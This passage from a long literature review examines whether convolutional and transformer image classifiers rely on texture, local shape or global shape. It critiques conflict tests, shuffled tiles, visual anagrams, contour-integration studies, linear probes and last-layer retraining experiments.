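The standard ResNet-50 lost almost half of its accuracy from the seams alone, even though every part of the object was still in place. Burgert and colleagues note that the seams also interrupt some real contours, so not all of this loss is an artefact. Since shuffling reduced accuracy more than the seams did in every case, they conclude that broken spatial structure is the main cause of the loss from shuffling. This is convincing for ConvNeXtV2, but less so for the ResNet-50 with modern training, where the seams account for about two-thirds of the total loss.

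Another possible explanation for the improvement from modern training is that the recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. Both produce training images with abrupt straight edges or missing parts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between such augmentations and their test images may affect their results, so a smaller drop after shuffling may partly reflect training on cut-up images.

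People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when nine large tiles changed places, although they presumably rely on an object's global shape. This is probably because a tile 75 pixels wide often contains enough of an object, such as a cat's whole face, to identify it. The same may be true for the networks, so the standard ResNet-50's 83.2% is weak evidence about its use of global shape.

### Comparing alterations of equal strength

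In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reply most directly to the claim that CNNs rely more on shape. They argue that a drop in accuracy depends on both how much the network relies on a cue and how much information about the category the alteration destroyed, so the amount of information destroyed has to be held constant before drops are compared.

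They estimate it without using any of the networks under test. A fixed procedure describes each image by the strength of its patterns at several scales and in several regions. A standard statistical method then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs. Let $S_B$ be the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread of the images around the average of their own category. The separability of the categories and its loss are

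$$J=\frac{S_B}{S_W},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an alteration lowers $J$ from 4 to 1, for example, its SDI is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues applied many strengths of a texture-suppressing and a shape-suppressing alteration, and compared the networks' accuracy where the two had similar SDI values. All five of their CNNs, including a ResNet-50, kept less accuracy without texture than without shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

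However, the matching may not have reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. To reduce texture, they used Gaussian blur, which also softens edges. To disrupt shape, they replaced the shuffled tiles with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. Even before matching by SDI, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion at one representative setting of each. Their ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blur and 72.3% after distortion.

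The change from tiles to bending probably matters more than the change of filter. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur together with rotated tiles, and found much the same pattern as with their main alterations. Bending moves contours without cutting them, so an ear may become crooked but remain recognisable. The usual edge measures compare edges position by position, and Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a photograph by five pixels lowers them sharply. A low score on these measures doesn't establish that the local shapes are gone, even though bending destroys at least as much shape by them as shuffling 36 tiles does.

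The index also has a weakness. It describes each photograph with up to 512 numbers, finds the combinations of those numbers that best separate the photographs, and then measures the clean separability on the same 800 photographs. Some of that separation must be overfitting, which almost any change to the images would undo. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they used. They are still right in their main point that the raw percentages in the first table are not enough to rank shape above texture.

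### Testing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues approach the problem through sensitivity, using a new set of test images, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image presents either shape or texture, but not both. It has 20 classes based on ImageNet. Ten have a distinctive form, such as hourglass and iPod, and the other ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts small patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. There are 300 source images per class, 6,000 in all.

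People recognise the new cues far more reliably than the old ones. Of the 88 survey participants, 66 judged the new images and 22 judged the old conflict images. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture and from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape. People identified 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures correctly, while the ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 46% on the shapes and 63% on the textures. Both cues are now recognisable, but they are still not equally easy for people or for networks.

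The scoring is new as well. Kim and colleagues object to the reduced set of categories in the conflict test, because a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and whose second is "cat" can then get credit for seeing a cat. They rank all the classes by the network's scores and use the position $r_i$ of the correct class for image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}.$$

They calculate the sensitivity separately for the shape images and the texture images. If the correct class comes first, second and hundredth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50, whereas the accuracy is 0.33. The shape and texture sensitivities would also distinguish Kim and colleagues' two hypothetical models, which have the same shape bias although one recognises ten times as many of the cues.

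An ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), although its shape bias in the conflict test is only 22%. The conflict test therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a network can recognise shape. A network with strong adversarial training, which uses images perturbed on purpose to cause errors, has a shape bias of 74%, but its sensitivity to shape is 0.429, lower than that of the ordinary network.

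Kim and colleagues then compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. ImageNet accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. One modern training recipe raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1%, and also raised shape sensitivity to 0.831 and texture sensitivity to 0.674. This counts against the idea that a network has to become less sensitive to texture to become more sensitive to shape. The correlation does not show that greater sensitivity causes the higher accuracy, since better training could improve the recognition of almost any image.

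The pattern changes when the architecture varies and the training stays the same. CNNs with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. At one extreme, BagNet-9, a version of Brendel and Bethge's patch-limited network with a receptive field 9 pixels wide, scored 0.052 for shape and 0.719 for texture. The very deep ResNet-152 scored 0.638 and 0.518.

REFINED-BIAS has its own limits. Its shape images and texture images show different classes, so a network may score higher on one cue because hourglasses are easier to recognize than corals. The shape images, which are white lines on black, also look very different from photographs, though the networks did much better on them than on the conflict images. Kim and colleagues support their benchmark partly by showing that it measures more shape preference after kinds of training they expected to increase it.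 This supports the benchmark only if their expectations were right. With less distinctive classes, none of those kinds of training produced a significant change.

### Words and facts

Some of the dispute is about what to call the cues. A 37-pixel tile from a photograph of a dog may contain an eye and some fur. Burgert and colleagues count the form of the eye as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shapes, and allowed a texture to include local shapes if they recur across a region. A network that depends on small parts wherever they occur therefore fits Burgert and colleagues' "local shape" and comes close to Geirhos and colleagues' "local texture". In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kayyam attributes much of the disagreement to such in-between cues, arguing that researchers have mistaken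 sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape.

The word "bias" causes a similar problem because it can mean either a preference for a cue or reliance on it. Geirhos and colleagues measured preference, while Burgert and colleagues measured reliance, so their measurements may be compatible even though the titles of their papers contradict each other. The made-up classifier above, for example, always prefers texture but relies on neither cue. The two kinds of test can also agree, as they did in Kayyam's toy experiment with textured squares and circles.

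Better definitions would leave some factual questions open. A single eye is not a texture under anyone's definition, because its image statistics differ from those of the surrounding fur. Whether a network needs the eye or the fur is therefore a factual question, as is which it relies on more when the alterations to each destroy the same amount of information. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues disagree about that ranking, at least for the alterations each group chose. Testing shuffled tiles, bent images and both filters on the same networks at matched strength would show how much of the disagreement comes from the alterations. Two other open questions are how much the background texture contributed to the original result and whether people would choose shape as often if the answer screen showed words instead of silhouettes.

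## Local shape and global shape

When a network classifies the elephant-skinned cat as a cat, the answer counts towards its shape bias score whether the network used the cat's global shape or only a local shape such as the pointed ears. A network could therefore score as shape-biased by recognising short stretches of contour wherever they occur, much as a texture-biased network recognises fur.

Researchers separate local shape from global shape by rearranging an object's parts while leaving each part intact, or by damaging its contours while keeping the parts in place. Rearranging the parts should most impair recognition that depends on global shape, and damaging the contours should most impair recognition that depends on local shape.

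### Scrambled and serrated silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with little or no helpful texture. They counted an answer as correct if it named the object whose shape the image showed. VGG-19, the better of the two networks, had these results:

| | Images | Correct first choice | Correct in top five |
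|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of the 40 images. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

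People had no difficulty with the outlines, but VGG-19 often classified them as other things made of thin black lines on white. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the 40. The network did much better on the black silhouettes, roughly matching the 40% accuracy that Kubilius and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016). But when Baker and colleagues changed the silhouettes to white on black, the number it classified correctly fell from 20 to 7, although the contours were the same.

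VGG-19 must have used some kind of shape to recognise half of the black silhouettes. Baker and colleagues proposed that networks recognise local contour features and ignore how these fit together. The network's errors are consistent with this. For a silhouette of a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, its top five answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but whose overall shapes are nothing like a bear's. The proposal would also explain the difference in results between man-made objects and animals. A hammer can be identified almost by its claw alone, while many animals have similar local contours and differ mainly in their proportions.

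To test the idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and rearranged the parts of each. Ten students who saw the scrambled versions for one second named 28% of them on average, though another passage of the paper gives 23%. They named about 97% of the unscrambled silhouettes from the same session. VGG-19's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six scrambled silhouettes, and for the shirt it gave "sweatshirt".

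A second set of images kept the arrangement intact but gave the same six silhouettes saw-toothed edges. Ten other students named 92% of these correctly. VGG-19 never placed the correct label in its top five, and on average ranked it 96th out of 1,000.

People and the network thus showed opposite patterns, which is strong evidence that VGG-19 depended much more on local contour than people did. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have no access to global shape, but six silhouettes are too few to support that. The network also became less confident after scrambling, which the labels alone don't show. On average, it gave the correct class 2.26 times as much probability before scrambling as after. It may have used the arrangement of the parts, but scrambling also breaks some local contours, which could explain the drop. The jagged edges are hard to interpret because they added misleading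 local detail, and VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles. A network with a weak sensitivity to global shape could have made the same mistakes.

### Larger tests with rearranged shapes

In *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020), Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to tell circles from squares. When shown large squares made of small curved pieces and large circles made of small corners, the networks mostly classified the figures by their pieces. After retraining with pieces that did not predict the answer, the networks gave the answer that matched the overall shape much more often. Further tests found no sensitivity to how the pieces were arranged, so a network can give that answer without using the arrangement.

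Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used silhouettes of animals. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. The altered animal keeps nearly all of its local contour, but its hind legs, for example, are under its head. People recognised fewer of the altered animals than of the intact ones, while the accuracy of CNNs hardly changed. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain did not remove this difference between people and networks.

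The flip does little to a symmetrical animal, however, and silhouettes leave out everything inside the outline.

Another way to describe the difference is to treat a contour as a sum of waves. The slow waves give its overall form, and the fast waves give its small bumps. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024) describe people as much more sensitive to the slow waves than ImageNet-trained networks are.

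### Visual anagrams

A network that ignores the arrangement of parts can still classify a scrambled silhouette correctly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with pairs of pictures made of the same pieces. Sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A classifier that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and get at least one wrong.

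They made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated what noise to remove to make the current arrangement look more like a wolf, and what noise to remove to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The method then rearranged the second estimate to match the first arrangement and combined the two. In the end, the same pieces formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories, in the style of a black painting on a grey background.

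The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model classifies both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both pictures correct}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A model guessing at random among nine categories would get both pictures in a pair right about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81). A model that classified half of the pictures correctly could score anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how often its correct answers fell in the same pair.

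Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The results for some of them, converted from percentages into numbers of pairs, were:

| Model | Training | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9, BagNet-17, BagNet-33 | Class labels | 2, 1, 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 |
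| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 56 |

The best models performed almost as well as the human participants, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and chose among nine icons. ImageNet accuracy does not explain the differences between models. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels had an accuracy of 76.35% and the SigLIP model of the same size had 74.96%, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs.

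To find out how the high-scoring models achieved their scores, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in DINOv2, which divides the picture into patches 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information only with patches within one or two steps of it. The score fell sharply when they did this in the middle layers. It changed little when they allowed attention only to patches farther away. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

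They also compared the models' internal responses to different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar responses, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. In the last layers, the responses to two wolves made of different pieces were more similar than the responses to a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces still produced the more similar responses in the last layers. A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the high-scoring models preserve information about the position of each patch into deeper layers.

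A network might solve the anagrams without using global shape, because moving the pieces creates new seams, and it might recognise an eye or an ear that forms across one. As evidence against this, Doshi and colleagues note that the BagNets solved almost no pairs, although their receptive fields of up to 33 pixels can cover a seam. This rules out only very small windows. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, so a network that combined information over 100 pixels could detect a face spread across several pieces without using the rest of the animal. The attention experiment does not rule this out either, because it counts patches as "distant" from only three steps, or 42 pixels, away.

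A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the pictures are paintings and a network trained only on photographs may fail to recognise them for reasons unrelated to arrangement. DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, which may help them with paintings. Testing the models on paintings made the same way but without the shared pieces would show how much of the gap comes from the medium. Even so, a model cannot solve 56 of 72 pairs without using how features are arranged over a considerable distance.

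### A high shape bias without global shape

The shape bias score reveals little about how these same models use arrangement. Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images, adversarial training and silencing all but the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias substantially, but none raised the anagram score more than modestly. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The comparison used the corrected version of shape bias, which also takes shape match into account, so the result is not simply due to networks that recognise neither cue.

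Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal global shape bias?* that networks trained on stylised pictures learn to ignore style, but that their preference for shape comes mainly from local detail. Their test presents a photograph alongside two synthetic versions that keep its textures but disrupt its global structure, and the network has to pick out the original. Networks that did well on conflict images did not do especially well on this test.

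Doshi and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and found that its decisions often depended on small, richly textured fragments of the object. Such maps are only a rough guide to what a network computes, but these agree with the anagram results.

In the conflict test, removing the conflicting texture from the background while leaving it on the object raised the corrected shape bias consistently across the 86 models. Training on stylised images raises it by about the same amount on the standard conflict images. The object's shape was the same in both versions of the test, so a large part of the texture bias in the original version depends on the background.

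### Broken contours

A person can recognise a frying pan in a drawing with most of its lines missing. To do this, they join the remaining fragments into one continuous form, which psychologists call contour integration. The task tests something close to global shape, because no single fragment identifies the object.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested contour integration with 48 everyday objects from 12 categories. They replaced each object's contours with short line segments that follow the contour or with round dots, which have no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fitted without overlap. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Half of the people saw segments and half saw dots.

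The study included 1,038 networks. Some of them could answer directly through their ImageNet classes. For all of them, the researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of a frozen network, on 120 other fragmented images at each level. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results for people and for publicly available pre-trained networks give approximately these accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

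| | 12% of fragments | 35% of fragments | 100% of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks with a linear probe | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Networks answering directly | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Nearly all the networks that answered directly failed, although most of them recognised the complete contours. With a probe, the average network matched people on the sparsest pictures, but additional fragments helped it much less than they helped people. The best predictor of accuracy was the number of training images, with a correlation of 0.81, and architecture mattered relatively little. Networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Without a probe, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts text and images, performed almost as well as people.

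Lonnqvist and colleagues found that people and networks both recognised objects better from segments than from dots. They call this difference integration bias, and it was larger in networks trained on more data. They take it as a sign that a network joins the fragments. That interpretation needs caution, because a segment, unlike a dot, shows the direction of the contour at its position. A network that used only local contour could therefore recognise objects better from segments without joining them.

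The other claim is that contour integration leads to shape bias. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs and dot pictures reached a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. But the dot pictures were grey and had no natural texture, which alone could have made the network rely less on texture. The reverse comparison is more informative. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had barely half the human integration bias, despite its high shape bias.

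Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) summarise the same experiment, with 50 people and 1,038 networks, more pessimistically in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*. They write that all the networks performed far below people on fragmented images, and that contour integration seemed unrelated to a network's general ability to recognise objects. This description fits the networks that answered directly, most of which performed close to chance. It is harder to reconcile with the 2025 results for linear probes, in which the most extensively trained networks came much closer to people.

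### Shading inside the outline

Shading within an object's outline, and the shadows that one part casts on another, also convey its shape. Filled silhouettes remove these cues, so a network might seem insensitive to shape only because most of the shape information is missing. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, using 100 computer models of objects from ten categories. They rendered each object from 12 directions and combined every view with 100 textures, producing 120,000 images. They made one version with shading and shadows and another in which the texture filled a flat silhouette.

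The five networks were a vision transformer, a Swin transformer (which restricts attention to local windows) and three versions of ResNet-50, trained on ordinary, stylised or blurred images. Their average results were:

| | Shape match | Texture match | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat silhouette | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| With shading and shadows | 46% | 19% | 70% |

Shading raised shape bias by 14 points although the outline stayed the same. Without shading, four of the five networks still chose shape more often than texture, including the ordinary ResNet-50, which had a shape bias of 56%. The black background probably helped, since here too the conflicting texture covered only the object. Training on stylised images added only two points to ResNet-50's shape bias on the flat images, so the effect of this training on the usual conflict test does not fully carry over to other pictures.

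People still did far better than the networks. When asked to name the shape, 125 students were right for 87% of the flat images and 92% of the shaded ones. The students' task was easier, because nobody told the networks which cue to name. But the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 62% of the flat images, so they would have done worse than people even if they had named the shape in all of those cases.

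Cutler and colleagues then asked whether people and networks use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form. If they do, shading should help most from unusual angles, where the outline is least informative. People showed this pattern. Shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% for unusual views and left it at 95% for typical ones. The networks showed the opposite pattern, gaining 12 points for typical views and 8 for unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that networks treat shading as a surface pattern familiar from training photographs, instead of using it to work out the object's structure.

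After further training to name the shape in shaded images, however, the vision transformer correctly classified more than 97% of all the images, with or without shading. This was true even of unusual views when it had trained only on typical ones. But the training and test images showed the same 100 objects, so the network may have learned those particular objects rather than a general way of recognising shape.

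### Whether any network uses global shape

The widest comparison of networks with people on shape alone is a 2026 study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some images were black silhouettes, and some were isolated textures, such as fur without a contour. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which preserves the object's internal details but removes the single large outline. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), no network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks were consistently worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object.

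This evidence for scepticism is broader and more current than the six scrambled silhouettes of 2018, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Networks can be worse than people at recognising silhouettes and still be able to use global shape. Silhouettes lack internal contours, shading and texture, so a network that normally combines these cues with the global arrangement will do badly on silhouettes.

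The claim that no network uses global shape is therefore too strong. It is clearly wrong for the best models on the anagrams, unless "global" has to mean the entire object. It is doubtful even for the ordinary ResNet-50, which solved 12 of the 72 pairs when guessing would solve about one, although it may have used medium-sized features that cross the seams. The claim is better supported for older CNNs. AlexNet and VGG-19 depended mainly on local contour in several kinds of image, as did the networks retrained on circles and squares.

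Stylised training can raise a model's shape bias score without much improvement on the anagrams, so the high scores of some very large models do not by themselves show that these models use global shape. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP solved the anagrams, which is better evidence. It is unclear whether this is due to their training data, training method or size, because they differ from the ordinary ResNet-50 in all three.

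## Shape information a network holds but does not use

A network that labels the elephant-skinned cat "elephant" may still have extracted the cat's outline in one of its layers. The conflict test records only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the network failed to extract the outline or extracted it and gave it too little weight. If the network did extract the outline, retraining a small part of it might be enough to change its answers; otherwise, it has to learn new features.

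### Reading shape from the activations

Researchers usually look for such information with a linear probe. They choose a layer, pass images through the network and record the layer's activations for each image as a list of numbers $h$. The network's own weights stay frozen. The probe then learns a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for every class $c$, and computes the probabilities

$$p_c=\operatorname{softmax}_c(w_c\cdot h+b_c).$$

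Finally, researchers measure the probe's accuracy on images outside its training set. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to recognise shapes by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Hermann and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the conflict images, one to name the shape and one to name the texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. The table compares the probes with the networks' own answers:

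| | Shape named | Texture named |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, own answers | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, own answers | 15.7% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-50, probes before the final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |

Both networks answered mostly by texture, yet the probes could name the shape about four times as often as the networks did.

The comparison between the shape and texture probes is less secure, because the test was easier for shape. In each category, Hermann and colleagues held out one of the ten photographs and one of the three texture images, and tested the probes on all conflict images made from either. If the combinations are spread evenly, about three-quarters of the test images have an outline that appeared with another texture in the probes' training images, while only about one-sixth have a texture image that was used in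 training. AlexNet's higher figure for shape may partly reflect this difference.

Comparisons between layers do not have this problem. In AlexNet, accuracy for shape fell through the fully connected layers that follow the convolutions, while accuracy for texture rose. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell when the network averaged each feature map over all positions, just before its classification layer. A probe on these averages has to give every position the same weight, so it cannot use where a feature occurred. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

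### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information from which a weighted sum can recover the class. It does not show that the network uses this information, because the probe learns its own weights from its own labels. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues showed how much the labels matter by training a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of a similar AlexNet, but with ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. It classified the conflict images by shape in 18.2% of cases and by texture in 36.5%, much like the complete network. This classifier bypassed the later layers and still had a texture bias, so the loss of shape information in those layers cannot be the main reason for AlexNet's bias.

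A probe can also detect a weak signal among much stronger ones. To see which signal dominates, Hermann and colleagues classified each conflict image by the labels of its five nearest neighbours in the network's activations. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the resulting label matched the texture for 60.5% of the images and the shape for 4.3%. Shape may be readable from these activations, but texture largely determines which images are close together.

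A probe result well above chance does not prove that a network *learned* to represent shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained probes on networks with random weights, using images of large letters composed of small ones. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the probes identified the large letter and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy each, where chance was 4.3%. Random filters evidently preserve much of the image. An untrained network is therefore a better baseline than chance, though these accuracies come from different images than the 77.9% above and cannot simply be subtracted from it.

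### How one feature can suppress another

Hermann and Lampinen also studied what training does to information that probes could already read from the untrained network. They made images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained networks to name one of these properties. After training, probes could generally read the trained property more accurately than before. They read the other properties less accurately than before, but still better than chance.

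When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. This order matched how easily probes could decode the properties before training. Training sometimes made the neglected property harder to decode, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen showed this in a small network without convolutions, using lists of zeros and ones instead of images. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the difficult one required combining several inputs. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that one matched only 80% of the time. Probes could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful, nonlinear probes did little better.

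A feature that a network does not use may therefore be largely missing from its activations. This could happen to global shape if texture is easier to extract from photographs, but the experiments do not establish that it is. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, shape was easier to extract than texture.

### How many units respond to shape

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a layer encodes each cue. They used AdaIN to repaint photographs in five textures. Two versions of the same photograph share their shape, while two different photographs in the same texture share their texture. For each unit $i$, they calculated the correlation $\rho_i$ between its responses to the two members of such pairs. If the responses follow a Gaussian distribution, they share at least

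$$-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

of information. A unit with a high correlation on the same-shape pairs responds to something that survives a change of texture.

Islam and colleagues added up the correlations for each cue and used a softmax to convert the totals, together with a baseline for everything else, into shares of the layer. The estimates for the 2,048 units of the last stage were:

| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
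|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 536 | 477 |

These numbers are estimates from a softmax, which gives every cue a share above zero, not counts of individual units. BagNet-9 processes only 9 × 9 pixels at a time, so it cannot represent the outline of an animal, yet it has an estimated 276 "shape" units, only 73 fewer than the ordinary ResNet-50. Some of these units probably respond to short edges that remain after the repainting, so the differences between networks are more informative than the totals.

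In ResNet-50, the share of shape units rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last. Training on stylised images hardly changed the share in the first three stages but raised it to 26.2% in the last. During training on either kind of image, the last stage's share of shape units grew and its share of texture units shrank.

To find out when the network acquires shape information, Islam and colleagues trained a small convolutional read-out to mark which parts of a photograph belong to an object. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area. A read-out on an untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0%. The score was 77.1% after the network had made 10 of its 90 training passes through ImageNet and 79.4% at the end, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came in the first 10 passes.

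A read-out can score well on this task without a representation of the whole silhouette, because it can classify each location separately as part of an object or not, and can use texture to do so. On photographs repainted in other textures, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 45.7%, compared with 60.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. The ordinary network's silhouettes evidently depended partly on familiar textures.

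### Retraining a small part of the network

If a network extracts shape but makes little use of it, changing a few weights should be enough to make it classify by shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* with a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The network's normalisation layers rescale the activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiply each feature map by one learned number and add another. Mummadi and colleagues used stylised images to adjust only these pairs of numbers and kept all the convolutional filters fixed.

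After the adjustment, the network identified the shape in 130 of 400 conflict images, up from 63. A network whose filters were also trained on stylised images identified it in 144. Among the 100 images whose texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, texture answers fell from 39 to 13. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that CNNs trained on ordinary photographs learn shape-based features but "assign little weight to them".

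The result is also compatible with the network forming new features. Normalisation layers occur throughout the network, and changing their parameters affects which activations the next step sets to zero, so later filters receive different inputs and can respond to different patterns. Hermann and Lampinen cite work by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos in which training *only* the normalisation parameters of a random network, which had no learned shape features to reweight, gave surprisingly high accuracy.

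Retraining only the last layer is a stricter test, because every feature before it stays exactly the same. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes this experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers discarded its classification layer and trained a new one on stylised images, or on stylised and ordinary images together. They compared the results with networks trained in full:

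| Part trained on the listed images | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Training a new last layer on both kinds of image produced most of the increase that full training did, at almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Training it on stylised images alone closed only about a fifth of the gap between 21.4% and 81.4%. It should have come much closer if the ordinary network's final features had contained all the shape information that the fully retrained network used. Some of the increase may also come from fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers.

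A network can also gain shape features without a higher shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on stylized images and ordinary photographs together, then on the photographs alone. Islam and colleagues estimate that it has 376 shape units, 27 more than the ordinary network, but its shape bias is only 20.5%. *Last Layer Re-Training* suggests that its last layer still gives more weight to texture. The extra training on photographs may also have weakened some shape features.

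Drawings provide further evidence that networks learn useful contour features. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) reports that a network trained on photographs could recognise drawings after only its later layers were retrained. The features in its early and intermediate layers were already sufficient, although drawings contain almost no natural texture.

### Whether the hidden information is global shape

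None of these results shows that the hidden information concerns global shape rather than local shape, such as that of an ear. A probe trained to identify cats can succeed by detecting pointed ears, even if the network does not represent how the ears relate to the body. A probe applied before the final pooling also has a separate weight for every position, so it could learn that pointed contours near the top and thin vertical ones near the bottom usually mean a cat. The network would then have supplied only the local contours, and the probe would have learned how they are arranged.

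Hermann and colleagues have a partial reply. They trained BagNet-17, which sees only 17 × 17 pixels at a time, to classify the conflict images by shape or by texture. It learned shape less well, and they infer that recognising the shape in these images requires global features. But an ear or a wheel is often wider than 17 pixels, so the result shows only that very small patches are less useful for shape. AlexNet and ResNet-50 could still be identifying shape from medium-sized parts.

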